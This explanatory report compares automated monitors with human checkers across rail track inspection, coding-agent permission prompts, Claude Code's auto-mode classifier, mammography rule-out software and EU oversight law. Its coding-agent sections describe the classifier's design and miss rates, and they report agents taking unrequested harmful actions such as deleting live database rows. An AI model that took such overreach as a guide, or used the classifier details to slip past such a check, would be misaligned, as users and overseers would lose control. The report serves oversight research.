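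Other results are more worrying for the railroads. BNSF reported more than 1,000 untested miles, and Union Pacific more than 100. Three Union Pacific routes exceeded the multiclass limit, though Union Pacific's groups are so small that a single serious defect could be enough to exceed it. Union Pacific also reported three derailments on waiver territory in just over a month. The union's letter does not give their causes, so they are not yet evidence for or against reduced inspection.

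Norfolk Southern's track through Altoona, Pennsylvania, came under the waiver on 2 August. Trains have derailed just west of the city four times in 2026, including on 11 August and 23 October. According to Altoona Mirror's *Norfolk Southern* (2026), the company says it has not reduced visual inspections in the region and uses the machines only as a supplement. If so, a cut in visual inspections can't have caused the August and October derailments.

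The same logic applies to good results. If a railroad holds a waiver but keeps inspecting twice a week, a year without derailments does not show that once a week is safe. The Federal Railroad Administration makes this point in its decision and requires each railroad to report how far it has cut inspections, for example to an average of 1.2 a week. The agency also wants evidence for the AAR's other claims, that the change brings earlier repairs, fewer injuries to inspectors and more efficient operations, but it made reporting on these voluntary, and CSX declined.

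Even railroads that do cut visits may need several years to produce a clear answer. If derailments on a territory average 11 a year, as they did on the pilot routes before the pilots, the yearly count will vary by chance between about 5 and 18, so a real increase of a quarter would be very hard to notice in one year. The waiver now covers more track than the pilots did, which helps only if railroads report their derailments and causes consistently. According to BMWED, BNSF's first submission contained no derailment data.

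Some members of Congress from both parties do not want to wait, and have sponsored the Secure Tracks Act, which would write the twice-weekly visual inspections into law. An amendment published by the House Transportation Committee would bar any waiver unless the alternative method detects every condition that federal rules define as unsafe. A geometry system could never meet that standard on its own. The inspectors in FRA's field test would not have met it either, since on average they missed more than half of the safety-critical problems.

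## Is an automated checker better than a person who approves nearly everything?

Unlike track inspectors, who are paid to look for defects, developers who supervise AI coding agents have to fit their checking around other work. Most commands these agents run on a developer's computer are harmless, but the wrong one can delete a customer database or publish a password. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, therefore used to show a permission prompt before running most commands, so that the user could approve or reject them.

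A busy user may answer dozens or hundreds of these prompts a day, nearly all for safe commands, which makes the safeguard a repetitive monitoring task. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97 percent of prompts but rejected 39 percent of the plans the agent proposed. Anthropic takes the contrast as a sign of approval fatigue, the habit of clicking "approve" without paying attention.

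The two rates do not prove this. If 97 percent of commands were safe, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97 percent, and people may reject a plan simply because they want to build the software differently. Developers' own accounts are better evidence. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked 107 software practitioners how they handle permission requests. About 48 percent said they read requests carefully, 34 percent skimmed them and 21 percent approved by default. A third had become less careful over time.

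Developers who review code carefully often still approve an agent's actions with little scrutiny. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61 percent often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of the others. Reviewing the code can't replace reviewing the actions, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished program. Developers who were aware of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely than others to approve actions without close review, even after Wu and colleagues allowed for how much each developer used agents.

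By Anthropic's count, a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, so for those users the alternative to an automated checker is no checker.

### How the automated checker works

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes auto mode, introduced in March 2026, in which a second AI model, the classifier, reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. Low-risk actions go ahead without review. For other actions, the classifier compares what the user asked for with what the agent is about to do. It does not see the agent's explanations, so a persuasive one cannot influence the decision.

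The classifier works in two stages. The first is quick and leans towards blocking. In Anthropic's tests it missed 6.6 percent of dangerous actions and wrongly stopped 8.5 percent of ordinary ones. The second stage rechecks whatever the first stops. This cut false alarms to 0.4 percent but raised misses to 17 percent. If 10 in every 10,000 actions were dangerous, adding the second stage would let through about one more of them and prevent roughly 810 false alarms.

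When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the job, so a false alarm causes little disruption. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans.

### The test with 1,053 people

Before changing the default, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. None of these commands ran. The testers blocked 143 of them (13.6 percent), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent).

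Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole table:

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

Together, the two checks would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. People blocked 15 percent of the commands that the classifier caught but 5 percent of those it missed, so the errors of people and the classifier overlapped. Radiologists and software in San Francisco also made overlapping errors.

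Testers blocked about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed level. The drop looks like the vigilance decrement, but it could also reflect differences between testers. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people, and those who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers. Even early in a session, testers let through about five in six dangerous commands, so fatigue within a session cannot explain most of the misses, and shorter sessions would not make these prompts a strong safeguard.

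A checker that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent, so false alarms matter too. Anthropic does not report how often the testers refused harmless commands. If they refused 3 percent, the rate at which ordinary users reject prompts, their d′, a measure of how well they distinguished harmful commands from harmless ones, would be about 0.8. The classifier's error rates from March give a d′ of about 3.6. These figures are rough because the inputs come from different groups and tests, but a difference in willingness to block could not explain such a large gap.

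### Would people do better with something to lose?

Anthropic sells the product and benefits when agents can run longer without interruption. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepted that constant approval does not keep people safe, but pointed out that the classifier still let 11 percent of the commands through. He also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about resistance to attack.

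The testers had no project or data of their own at risk. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82 percent of practitioners said they were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, like the one the testers used. Approving a deletion there is a much smaller mistake than at work. However, 64 percent said they checked unexpected requests more carefully, and the planted command should have been unexpected. A developer guarding a company's live database would probably catch more than 13.6 percent, but the study cannot show how many more.

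An independent experiment had a very different result. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. People who had to approve every action blocked 60 percent of these overreaching actions.

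Yan's participants also had nothing to lose, so the mock setting alone does not explain why Anthropic's testers did so badly. They answered only 18 prompts, all in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were overreaching. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many other technical commands. People can evidently do much better when prompts are few and readable and problems are common, but real coding sessions are rarely like that.

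In another of Yan's groups, a model approved eight actions by itself and passed the other ten, including all seven overreaching ones, to the participant. People still approved 46 percent of the seven. Removing safe actions from the stream saved them work without making them stricter. (Some of these approvals were arguably sensible. Most people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many users would welcome.)

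### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with auto mode. Deleting rows from a live database is one example of such harm.

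These users were not randomly assigned to a mode. Developers who work on live systems have more reason to approve actions by hand, and their agents can damage those systems, so manual sessions could contain more serious harm even if both kinds of checking worked equally well. Conversely, if cautious people prefer manual approval, the comparison understates the classifier's advantage.

The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose 63 sessions in each mode contain serious harm. If the safety systems flag 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto-mode sessions, the shares would be 6.3 and 2.4 percent, even though both modes have the same number of harmful sessions. Anthropic gives neither the number of sessions in each mode nor the share it flagged, so the reported gap could arise this way. It found a gap at every level of severity it tested, but both problems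 could affect every level.

### Why 17 percent in March and 11 percent in August?

The 17 percent miss rate from March comes from 52 real dangerous actions that Claude attempted while working for Anthropic's employees. An employee had refused each one at the time, or someone had flagged it later. The classifier missed about nine of them, so its true miss rate on such actions could plausibly be from 9 to 30 percent, a range that includes August's 11 percent. Anthropic also improved the classifier between the two tests.

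However, the tests also involved different kinds of danger. In August, clearly dangerous commands replaced ordinary prompts, while the March actions were attempts to finish the user's task that went too far. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, someone who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the change's history.

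The March figure is probably the better guide for an ordinary user whose agent is overeager, despite the small sample. In March, Anthropic described auto mode as "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" of high-stakes systems, and in August it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Automated checkers have also let dangerous actions through in outside stress tests.

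Auto mode also lets agents run for longer, which gives them more chances to do damage. If people miss 86 percent of dangerous actions and the classifier misses 17 percent, an agent would have to attempt about five times as many dangerous actions in auto mode before more got through than under human review. For people as alert as those in Yan's experiment, who missed 40 percent, the figure is a little over two times. If a reviewer catches as many dangerous actions as the classifier does, any increase in attempts would let more through.

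### The case for redesigning the human's job

Mitchell and colleagues argue that current designs give people a job nobody could do well, since users must pursue their own goals while judging each of the agent's steps. On this view, such results don't show that people are unfit to oversee agents. Their remedies include showing related actions in one batch, asking users to record their own view before they see the agent's, and giving the review to someone who does not benefit from approval.

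Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop. Developers often use human approval as a sign of success when they train and evaluate AI systems. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour agents that produce confident summaries and easily skimmed plans, which would weaken oversight further. The researchers do not measure this effect. An automated permission checker would not remove this risk, because users would still be approving the finished work.

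An experiment on repeated work with a coding agent supports part of their case. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six short programming tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not reveal. Participants fixed only 28 of 71 such defects. In 79 percent of the cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

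In 65 of the 71 cases, they did more than run the required checks, but many only reran the supplied example or asked the agent to review its own code. A permission classifier would not have helped, because writing a faulty billing function is not a dangerous action.

Halfway through, the researchers showed participants how well their first three solutions had worked. The share of hidden defects they fixed then rose from 28 to 51 percent. They checked about as often as before, but more of them then recognised the defect. Every participant received the feedback, so practice may account for some of the improvement. A visible failure seemed to have a much briefer effect. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects in the task straight after one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. That last figure comes from six people, although it fits what researchers know about automation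 complacency.

A person's performance is not fixed, and the 13.6 percent partly reflects a badly designed task. But even after feedback, people who knew they were being studied missed about half of the hidden defects. Several proposed remedies would add work, and users who already switch off permission checks might switch those off too. For single commands, the evidence favours the classifier over the way most people use prompts now. The case for redesign is stronger for decisions that a classifier cannot make.

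### What should a person still review?

More developers have stepped in over an agent's direction than over its safety. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65 percent had intervened because the agent misunderstood the task or headed the wrong way, 51 percent because it changed more than they had asked, and 34 percent because it was about to run a risky command. Users know what they meant, but the classifier has to infer it, and wrong inferences about consent caused most of the March misses that Anthropic examined.

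This suggests leaving individual commands to the classifier and having a person approve the plan, settle ambiguous instructions and decide on changes that would be hard to undo. In the same survey, 65 percent of developers wanted the agent to check in before it changed critical, live or security-sensitive code, and 57 percent wanted it to check in when instructions were ambiguous. These requests need to stay rare, or people will start to approve them by habit too.

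An agent may not follow the plan a person approved, so someone also has to examine the result. In the programming experiment, participants found the defects when they tested a requirement that the supplied checks had not covered. Inspecting a line-by-line list of changes may also help. Developers who did this were less likely to approve destructive commands without close review, though they may have been more careful to begin with.

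Users can also limit in advance what an agent can reach. Willison favours running agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm, a safeguard that works even when nobody is paying attention. But people may be reluctant to commit to firm limits. A third group in Yan's experiment set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions the assistant asked about. Overall, they blocked only 40 percent of overreaching actions, a smaller share than people who had no rules and decided on each action individually.

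If a person makes the final decision on every blocked action, they may release some of the dangerous ones. If 10 of 10,000 actions were dangerous, the classifier, at its March error rates, would block about 8 of them and 40 harmless ones. A person could easily review those 48 actions, but if they approved dangerous actions as often as Yan's participants approved the overreaching ones that a model passed to them, they would release nearly 4 of the 8. Leaving the block in place while the agent looks for another route avoids this. For the most serious category, sending code or secrets outside the organisation, Anthropic requires the user to leave auto mode or run the command personally, which is harder to do by reflex than clicking "approve".

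### Who checks the classifier?

Manual approval at least showed each command to a person. In auto mode, users have little reason to look at the actions the classifier allowed, and Wu and colleagues found that only 20 percent of the developers they surveyed logged or audited their agents' actions.

Anthropic built both the agent and the classifier, commissioned the tests and used a model to grade the harm in real sessions. If the classifier wrongly classifies an action as one the user agreed to, a similar grading model may make the same error, and the session will not count as one with unrequested harm. Outside firms ran some of the tests on cases Anthropic had not seen, which reduces this problem for those tests but not for the comparison of real sessions.

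A more convincing study would randomly assign developers to manual approval or auto mode for work on their own projects. People outside the company would count harmful actions and wrongly blocked ones across all sessions, whether or not a safety system had flagged them. The results would still apply to only one version of the classifier, and Anthropic changed versions within five months of launch.

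## How can an organisation find out what its automated monitor misses?

The most direct way is to have people audit a random sample of the cases that the machine has cleared. Nash and colleagues suggest this for chest X-rays that software reports on its own. Random selection gives every missed event the same chance of being found, including kinds that nobody thought to look for. But missed events are so rare among cleared cases that a sample may well contain none.

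### How many cases does an audit need?

Suppose that a share p of the cleared cases contain an event (the false omission rate) and that auditors recognise every event they see. The chance that a random sample of n cases contains no events is (1 − p)ⁿ. Auditors who find nothing can rule out any value of p so high that a clean sample would have been unlikely. With the usual cut-off of 5 percent, the upper limit for p is the solution of

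(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If reviewers check n items that the monitor passed and find no misses, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the false omission rate is about 3 ÷ n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 such reviews, the rate could still be as high as 1 percent. Showing that it is below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 reviews with no misses.

Software that meets this standard will usually fail the test. In the San Francisco data, at the lower of the two thresholds, radiologists had caught a cancer in 0.073 percent of the examinations that Mirai cleared. A random sample of 3,000 cleared examinations would contain about two of these cancers on average, and would contain none only 11 percent of the time.

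| Cancers found in 3,000 reviews | Chance of this result if the true rate is 0.073% | Upper limit for the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 25% | 0.16% |
| 2 | 27% | 0.21% |
| 3 | 20% | 0.26% |
| 4 or more | 18% | 0.31% or higher |

A hospital would need roughly 77,000 reviews to have an 80 percent chance of showing that a rate of 0.073 percent is below 0.1 percent, which is nearly twice the number of examinations from 2006 to 2023 that Mirai cleared. Audits of a practical size are much better at detecting a serious failure. If the rate had risen to 1 percent, 300 reviews would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one event.

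Reading 3,000 mammograms for an audit takes about 13 hours at 16 seconds each, or 100 hours at two minutes each. Follow-up is the greater burden. Radiologists had needlessly recalled 2,444 women whose examinations Mirai would have cleared at the lower threshold. At that rate, an audit of 3,000 would flag about 180 healthy women while finding two cancers. A hospital can hardly ignore those flags, so the audit brings back some of the needless tests that rule-out would avoid.

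Auditors also miss events. They are subject to the low-prevalence effect too, and events are even rarer among cleared cases than in the full stream. If auditors catch a fraction a of the events in a sample of n cases, the upper limit after a clean audit becomes 3 ÷ (n × a). Wolfe's radiologists missed about 30 percent of the cancers planted in their normal workflow. If auditors do the same, a is 0.7, and 3,000 clean reviews show only that the rate is below 0.14 percent. The hospital would need about 4,300 to lower the limit to 0.1 percent.

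One possible remedy is to mix the audit cases with flagged ones and not tell readers which are which. In the invented stream, with a threshold of 60, the software flags 520 cases, of which 40 contain real events. If readers saw those together with 520 cleared cases, nearly 4 percent of the cases they read would contain an event, instead of 0.1 percent.

### Sampling near the threshold

An audit finds more missed events if it concentrates on cases that the software only just cleared. In the invented stream, the software clears 9,480 cases at a threshold of 60, and 10 of them contain an event. Eight of those events are among the 1,788 cases that scored between 30 and 60. An audit of 1,000 cases spread evenly across the cleared cases would find about one event. It would find about four if 900 of the 1,000 came from the 30 to 60 range.

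The organisation then has to correct for the uneven sampling. If it reviews a share f₁ of the higher-scoring cases and finds m₁ events, and reviews a share f₂ of the lower-scoring ones and finds m₂, its estimate is

total missed events = m₁ ÷ f₁ + m₂ ÷ f₂

Real software may separate cases less neatly. In San Francisco, the lost cancers made up 0.25 percent of examinations scoring between Mirai's two thresholds and 0.07 percent of those below both. With the higher threshold in use, 3,000 reviews of examinations between the thresholds would find seven or eight cancers, compared with five from an even sample.

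Concentrating the sample also leaves most of the cleared cases almost unchecked. In the invented stream, only 100 reviews would remain for the 7,692 cases that scored below 30. If those reviews found no events, the false omission rate could still be as high as 3 percent, or about 230 events, although the true number is two. An unusual tumour that the model does not recognise may well score this low. An organisation that worries about unfamiliar events therefore needs to spread a good part of its sample across all scores, even though most of those reviews will find nothing.

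### Planted test cases

An organisation can plant test examples of rare events instead of waiting for real ones. Many countries require such tests in airports. A system called threat image projection inserts a picture of a weapon or explosive into the X-ray of a passenger's bag, then tells the screener it was a test when they report it. In the United States, screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take remedial training.

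*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which airports that adopted the system detected more threats than airports that had not, and screeners found the work more engaging. The airports may have differed in other ways, and outsiders cannot easily check the system's current results because the performance data are classified.

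Becker and colleagues ran four experiments to see whether planted targets help people find real ones. Students looked for a T among Ls, or for either a T or an O among similar letters, and each real target appeared in 10 percent of displays. In some blocks, the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that always contained a target, and usually told the students afterwards where it was. The researchers counted only the results for the real displays.

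Students found more of the real targets when there were planted ones, but the gain depended on how well the planted targets matched the real ones. When all the planted targets were Ts, students became no better at finding Os, and vice versa. In the last experiment, with 81 students, four in five planted targets were of one kind. The detection rate rose from 70.5 to 78.9 percent for that kind and from 66.9 to 69.9 percent for the other, though the smaller rise could be due to chance.

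An eye-tracking experiment suggests that planted targets helped by changing where students looked first. Students started with letters resembling the target that the researchers planted most often, but they did not inspect more letters before giving up. In the other three experiments, they took slightly longer to report that a display had no target, so a more thorough search may explain some of the gain. Planted targets helped even without feedback, probably because they made targets seem more common.

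### Why did planted cases fail in another study?

Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, tested whether planted cases could replace the second reader in breast screening. In their version of double screening, two people searched every image and a third settled disagreements. In the alternative, one person searched each image and reviewers then checked the images that person had marked. The first person used the time saved to search extra images, with feedback. The extra images all contained a target, which raised the share of images with a target from 4 to 44 percent.

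In one experiment, people looked for faint letters on a noisy background. With planted cases, they probably found more targets and raised more false alarms, but there was only weak evidence that they got better at telling targets from noise. In another, people looked for fuzzy ovals that resembled tumours. They again found more targets with planted cases, but false alarms almost tripled, to about 20 percent, and they were no better at telling targets from noise than with double screening. Chen and Howe concluded that they could not recommend a clinical trial.

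These results conflict less with the later ones than they seem to. Becker and colleagues compared the same people with and without planted targets, whereas Chen and Howe's planted cases had to make up for the loss of a second reader. The tasks also differed. Someone who looks directly at a T can easily tell it from an L, so it helps to direct the eyes to the right place. A fuzzy oval can look much like the background even when viewed directly, and mammograms are often ambiguous in the same way. With such images, a greater willingness to report produces false alarms as well as hits.

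Becker and colleagues think their planted targets improved discriminability (the ability to tell targets from non-targets), but they could not calculate d′, which measures it, because their participants raised so few false alarms. As in the vigilance experiments, participants who had only become more willing to report a target could appear to have become better at detecting one. Chen and Howe note that earlier studies also disagreed. Bursts of frequent targets improved discriminability among cytologists and airport screeners but not among laboratory volunteers searching simulated luggage. Neither of the newer studies tested professionals.

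These disagreements matter less to an organisation that only wants to measure performance. The share of planted cases an auditor catches estimates *a* in the formula above, at least for events like the planted ones. If auditors catch 70 percent of planted cancers and find 7 real ones in a random sample, the sample probably contained about 10 real cancers. That estimate is too low if the real cancers are harder to see than the planted ones.

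Planted cases can test the software too, if they pass through the same equipment as real ones. In the earlier example, a new scanner cut the software's detection rate from 80 to 60 percent. A test with 100 events recorded on the new scanner would very probably reveal the drop, while one using stored images from the old scanner would still show a rate of about 80 percent.

Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors in an AI agent's output and giving supervisors who miss them a break, different work or retraining. They also suggest giving the agent impossible tasks, such as summarising a deleted file, to see whether it admits that it cannot do them. They warn that such tests are a form of workplace surveillance. An employer could use the results to judge staff, who might then concentrate on spotting tests.

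Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers used a planted command to measure how well people check an agent. It did not test whether planting commands regularly would make people better at checking.

### Forced review and unaided practice

Under forced review, a person decides a random share of the cases that a machine would otherwise have handled alone. Unlike a later audit, this can stop a mistake before it does harm. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, propose it for sailors who watch a submarine's computer network for intrusions while doing other work.

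In Conklin and colleagues' design, software handles most alerts and shows the sailor fewer low-value ones when the boat's depth, nearby traffic or manoeuvres suggest that the crew is busy. It records every alert it handles alone so that someone can check the decision later. Periodic forced reviews would keep the sailor in practice and make the automation seem less constant. Parasuraman's participants missed more failures when the automation's reliability was constant, so the reviews are a reasonable idea, but Conklin and colleagues have not tested them.

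Requiring users to review a small sample of the actions a classifier allows directly catches very few of the dangerous ones it misses. Suppose that 10 in every 10,000 actions by a coding agent are dangerous and the classifier misses 17 percent of them, as Anthropic's did in March. If users had to review 1 percent of the allowed actions, they would see one missed dangerous action for roughly every 590,000 actions the agent took, and they would still have to recognise it. The benefit has to come mainly from the practice users get and from what the organisation learns. Because nearly all the reviewed actions would be safe, users might soon approve these by habit too, unless some were planted tests.

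Mitchell and colleagues also propose that supervisors regularly do the underlying work without AI, or alternate between doing it with and without AI. They present this as a precaution against deskilling and have not compared different schedules. The Japanese endoscopists continued to do some work without the software and showed no decline, but the study had no comparison group that always used it.

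Unaided practice can also serve as an audit. Suppose software clears 60,000 examinations a year for a screening programme. If radiologists read every examination on one working day in 20, without seeing the software's results, they would review about 3,000 that it would have cleared. The programme would give up 5 percent of the reading it had saved. It would need to choose the days at random so that the patients were typical and staff could not treat the days as special.

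### Automatic return to human checking

An organisation can decide in advance that people will resume checking if some measure gets worse. The railway waiver works this way, and Claude Code goes back to asking the user after repeated blocks. With such a rule, managers do not have to decide, under pressure to save money, whether a bad month is serious enough to resume checking. Both examples are in use, but there is not yet a comparison of outcomes with and without the rule for either one.

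A rule for returning to human reading works only if the measure that triggers it changes when the monitor misses more events. Suppose a hospital audits 300 cases a month that the monitor has cleared, and returns to human reading if auditors find two or more missed events. The table assumes that auditors recognise every event in the sample.

| True false omission rate | Chance of a return in any month |
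|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4% |
| 0.2% | 12% |
| 1% | 80% |

If the rate stays at an acceptable 0.1 percent, the hospital will return to human reading needlessly about once every two years. If the rate doubles, the hospital will take about eight months on average to return to human reading. If it rises tenfold, the hospital will usually do so in the first month or two.

Some measures respond faster. In the scanner example, the number of flagged cases fell by more than two-thirds, which a hospital could notice within days. A limit on how far the flag rate may rise or fall costs almost nothing to run, but it would not detect a new kind of tumour the software had never been able to recognise.

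The organisation must also have enough people to take over from the software. In the invented example, a hospital that returned to full reading would have 10,000 cases to read instead of 520, about 19 times as many. A railroad that restores its second weekly visit only doubles its visits. Where software has replaced most of the staff, a smaller step may be more realistic, such as lowering the threshold or suspending the software for one type of scanner or patient. Otherwise, managers may find reasons not to follow their own rule.

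### A separate detector for unfamiliar cases

Another safeguard is a second program that measures how much a case differs from the main program's training examples. If the difference is large, a person sees the case even if the main program gave it a low score. This could help with a new scanner, a damaged image or a rare condition that changes the whole image. It is less likely to help with a small tumour in an otherwise ordinary mammogram.

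It also adds work. If the detector sent people an extra 2 percent of the invented stream, they would have to review 200 cases on top of the 520 flagged ones. Jaspers and colleagues suggested a similar approach for early cancer in the gullet, but it is still only a proposal.

There is better evidence for asking a second model a broader question. When Shin tried this, the second model caught every danger that the first model's reports had left out. But it worked from written descriptions that stated each danger plainly. A second model that has to find the danger in an image might miss the same faint signs as the first.

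### Does a legal duty of human oversight help?

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk, including some used in hiring, credit scoring and medicine. Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias.

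Article 14 does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set the date at 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products under existing EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Its stated reasons include delays in preparing technical standards. Most systems already in use on those dates will be exempt unless their design changes significantly. Providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

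The AI Act's clause on automation bias aims only to make overseers aware of the bias. Neither training nor instructions prevent it, so an overseer may be fully aware of it and still follow the machine. *Automation bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that the law focuses on providers and does not adequately address the design and working conditions that cause the bias. Even a well-designed interface may not prevent it if an employer gives one person 500 cases an hour.

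For some systems that identify people remotely, such as by their faces, Article 14 also requires two competent people to separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can make exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. This protects people from false matches but does not reveal misses, because nobody has to check the people whom the system failed to recognise. Article 14 also sets no minimum detection rate and does not require anyone to sample cleared cases, though another part of the Act covers monitoring products after they go on sale.

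Regulators will also have to decide what counts as effective oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two approaches. In one, an auditor uses a checklist to confirm that staff have had training and that there is a stop button. This is cheap, but oversight that passes may still not work. Claude Code's permission prompts would satisfy an item about overriding the system, because users can reject any command, yet testers approved 86 percent of the dangerous commands.

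Alternatively, an organisation can have overseers supervise the system for a set time and count how many of its errors they catch, much as it would with planted cases. This measures what matters, but it requires people who can run the test, and the results may not carry over to another workplace. It is also unclear how often to repeat the test after a software update or a change of staff. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the approaches, for example by testing people when a checklist gives no clear answer. They warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could pass as compliant.

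### Can such a duty do harm?

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on government algorithms and compared what people were expected to do with research on how they use algorithmic advice. In most of that research, people were poor at judging when an algorithm was wrong. In London, for example, police officers who checked the matches from a live facial recognition system judged three times as many matches to be correct as actually were.

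Green then argues that ineffective oversight does harm. It reassures the public, so an agency can adopt an algorithm that people would otherwise have rejected. When something goes wrong, the agency can blame the employee who approved the decision, even though managers and vendors chose the system and designed the job.

One of Green's main examples is a 2016 ruling by the Wisconsin Supreme Court. The court had doubts about a program that predicts whether offenders will commit more crimes, but allowed judges to consider its scores if they kept their discretion and received a list of warnings. It upheld the defendant's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score has no purpose if it can't change any sentence, and that if it can, the court should have examined whether the program was good enough.

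Green's evidence is strongest for predictions about people, where judges and officials may never learn whether they were right to override the algorithm. It is weaker for some monitoring tasks. In the MASAI trial, radiologists rejected most of the software's highest-risk flags and still found more cancers than two radiologists working without it. But they saw every mammogram, and the trial measured their results. A hospital that adopted rule-out, in which software clears some mammograms without a radiologist reading them, might not measure its results either, even if it named someone to oversee the software.

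Green proposes requiring a government agency to justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable and to give evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would review this before the agency could use the algorithm. This could prevent some bad purchases, but the evidence can become outdated when scanners, patients or staff change.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, accept that oversight can create an illusion of control and turn individuals into scapegoats. In response, they define oversight as effective when it makes harm less likely or less severe. To achieve this, overseers need the right information and the ability to notice and interpret signs of a problem. They also need the authority, skill and willingness to act, and an action that is practical at the time.

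By this standard, nobody can oversee individual cases under rule-out, because the overseer has no information about the cleared ones. Gaube and colleagues also describe oversight at other levels, where developers watch for patterns across many cases and compliance staff enforce rules. Random audits and planted cases belong at these levels. The framework is useful for finding gaps in a plan. When the researchers applied it to a hiring system, they noticed that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other. They have not shown that organisations using it suffer less harm.

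The framework and Green's critique both make human oversight depend on evidence that it works. A regulator could apply this by requiring regular reports on how many cleared cases people audited, how many events they found, and what share of planted events they caught. An organisation could still choose easy test cases or careless auditors, so the regulator would need to supply some of the planted cases itself.
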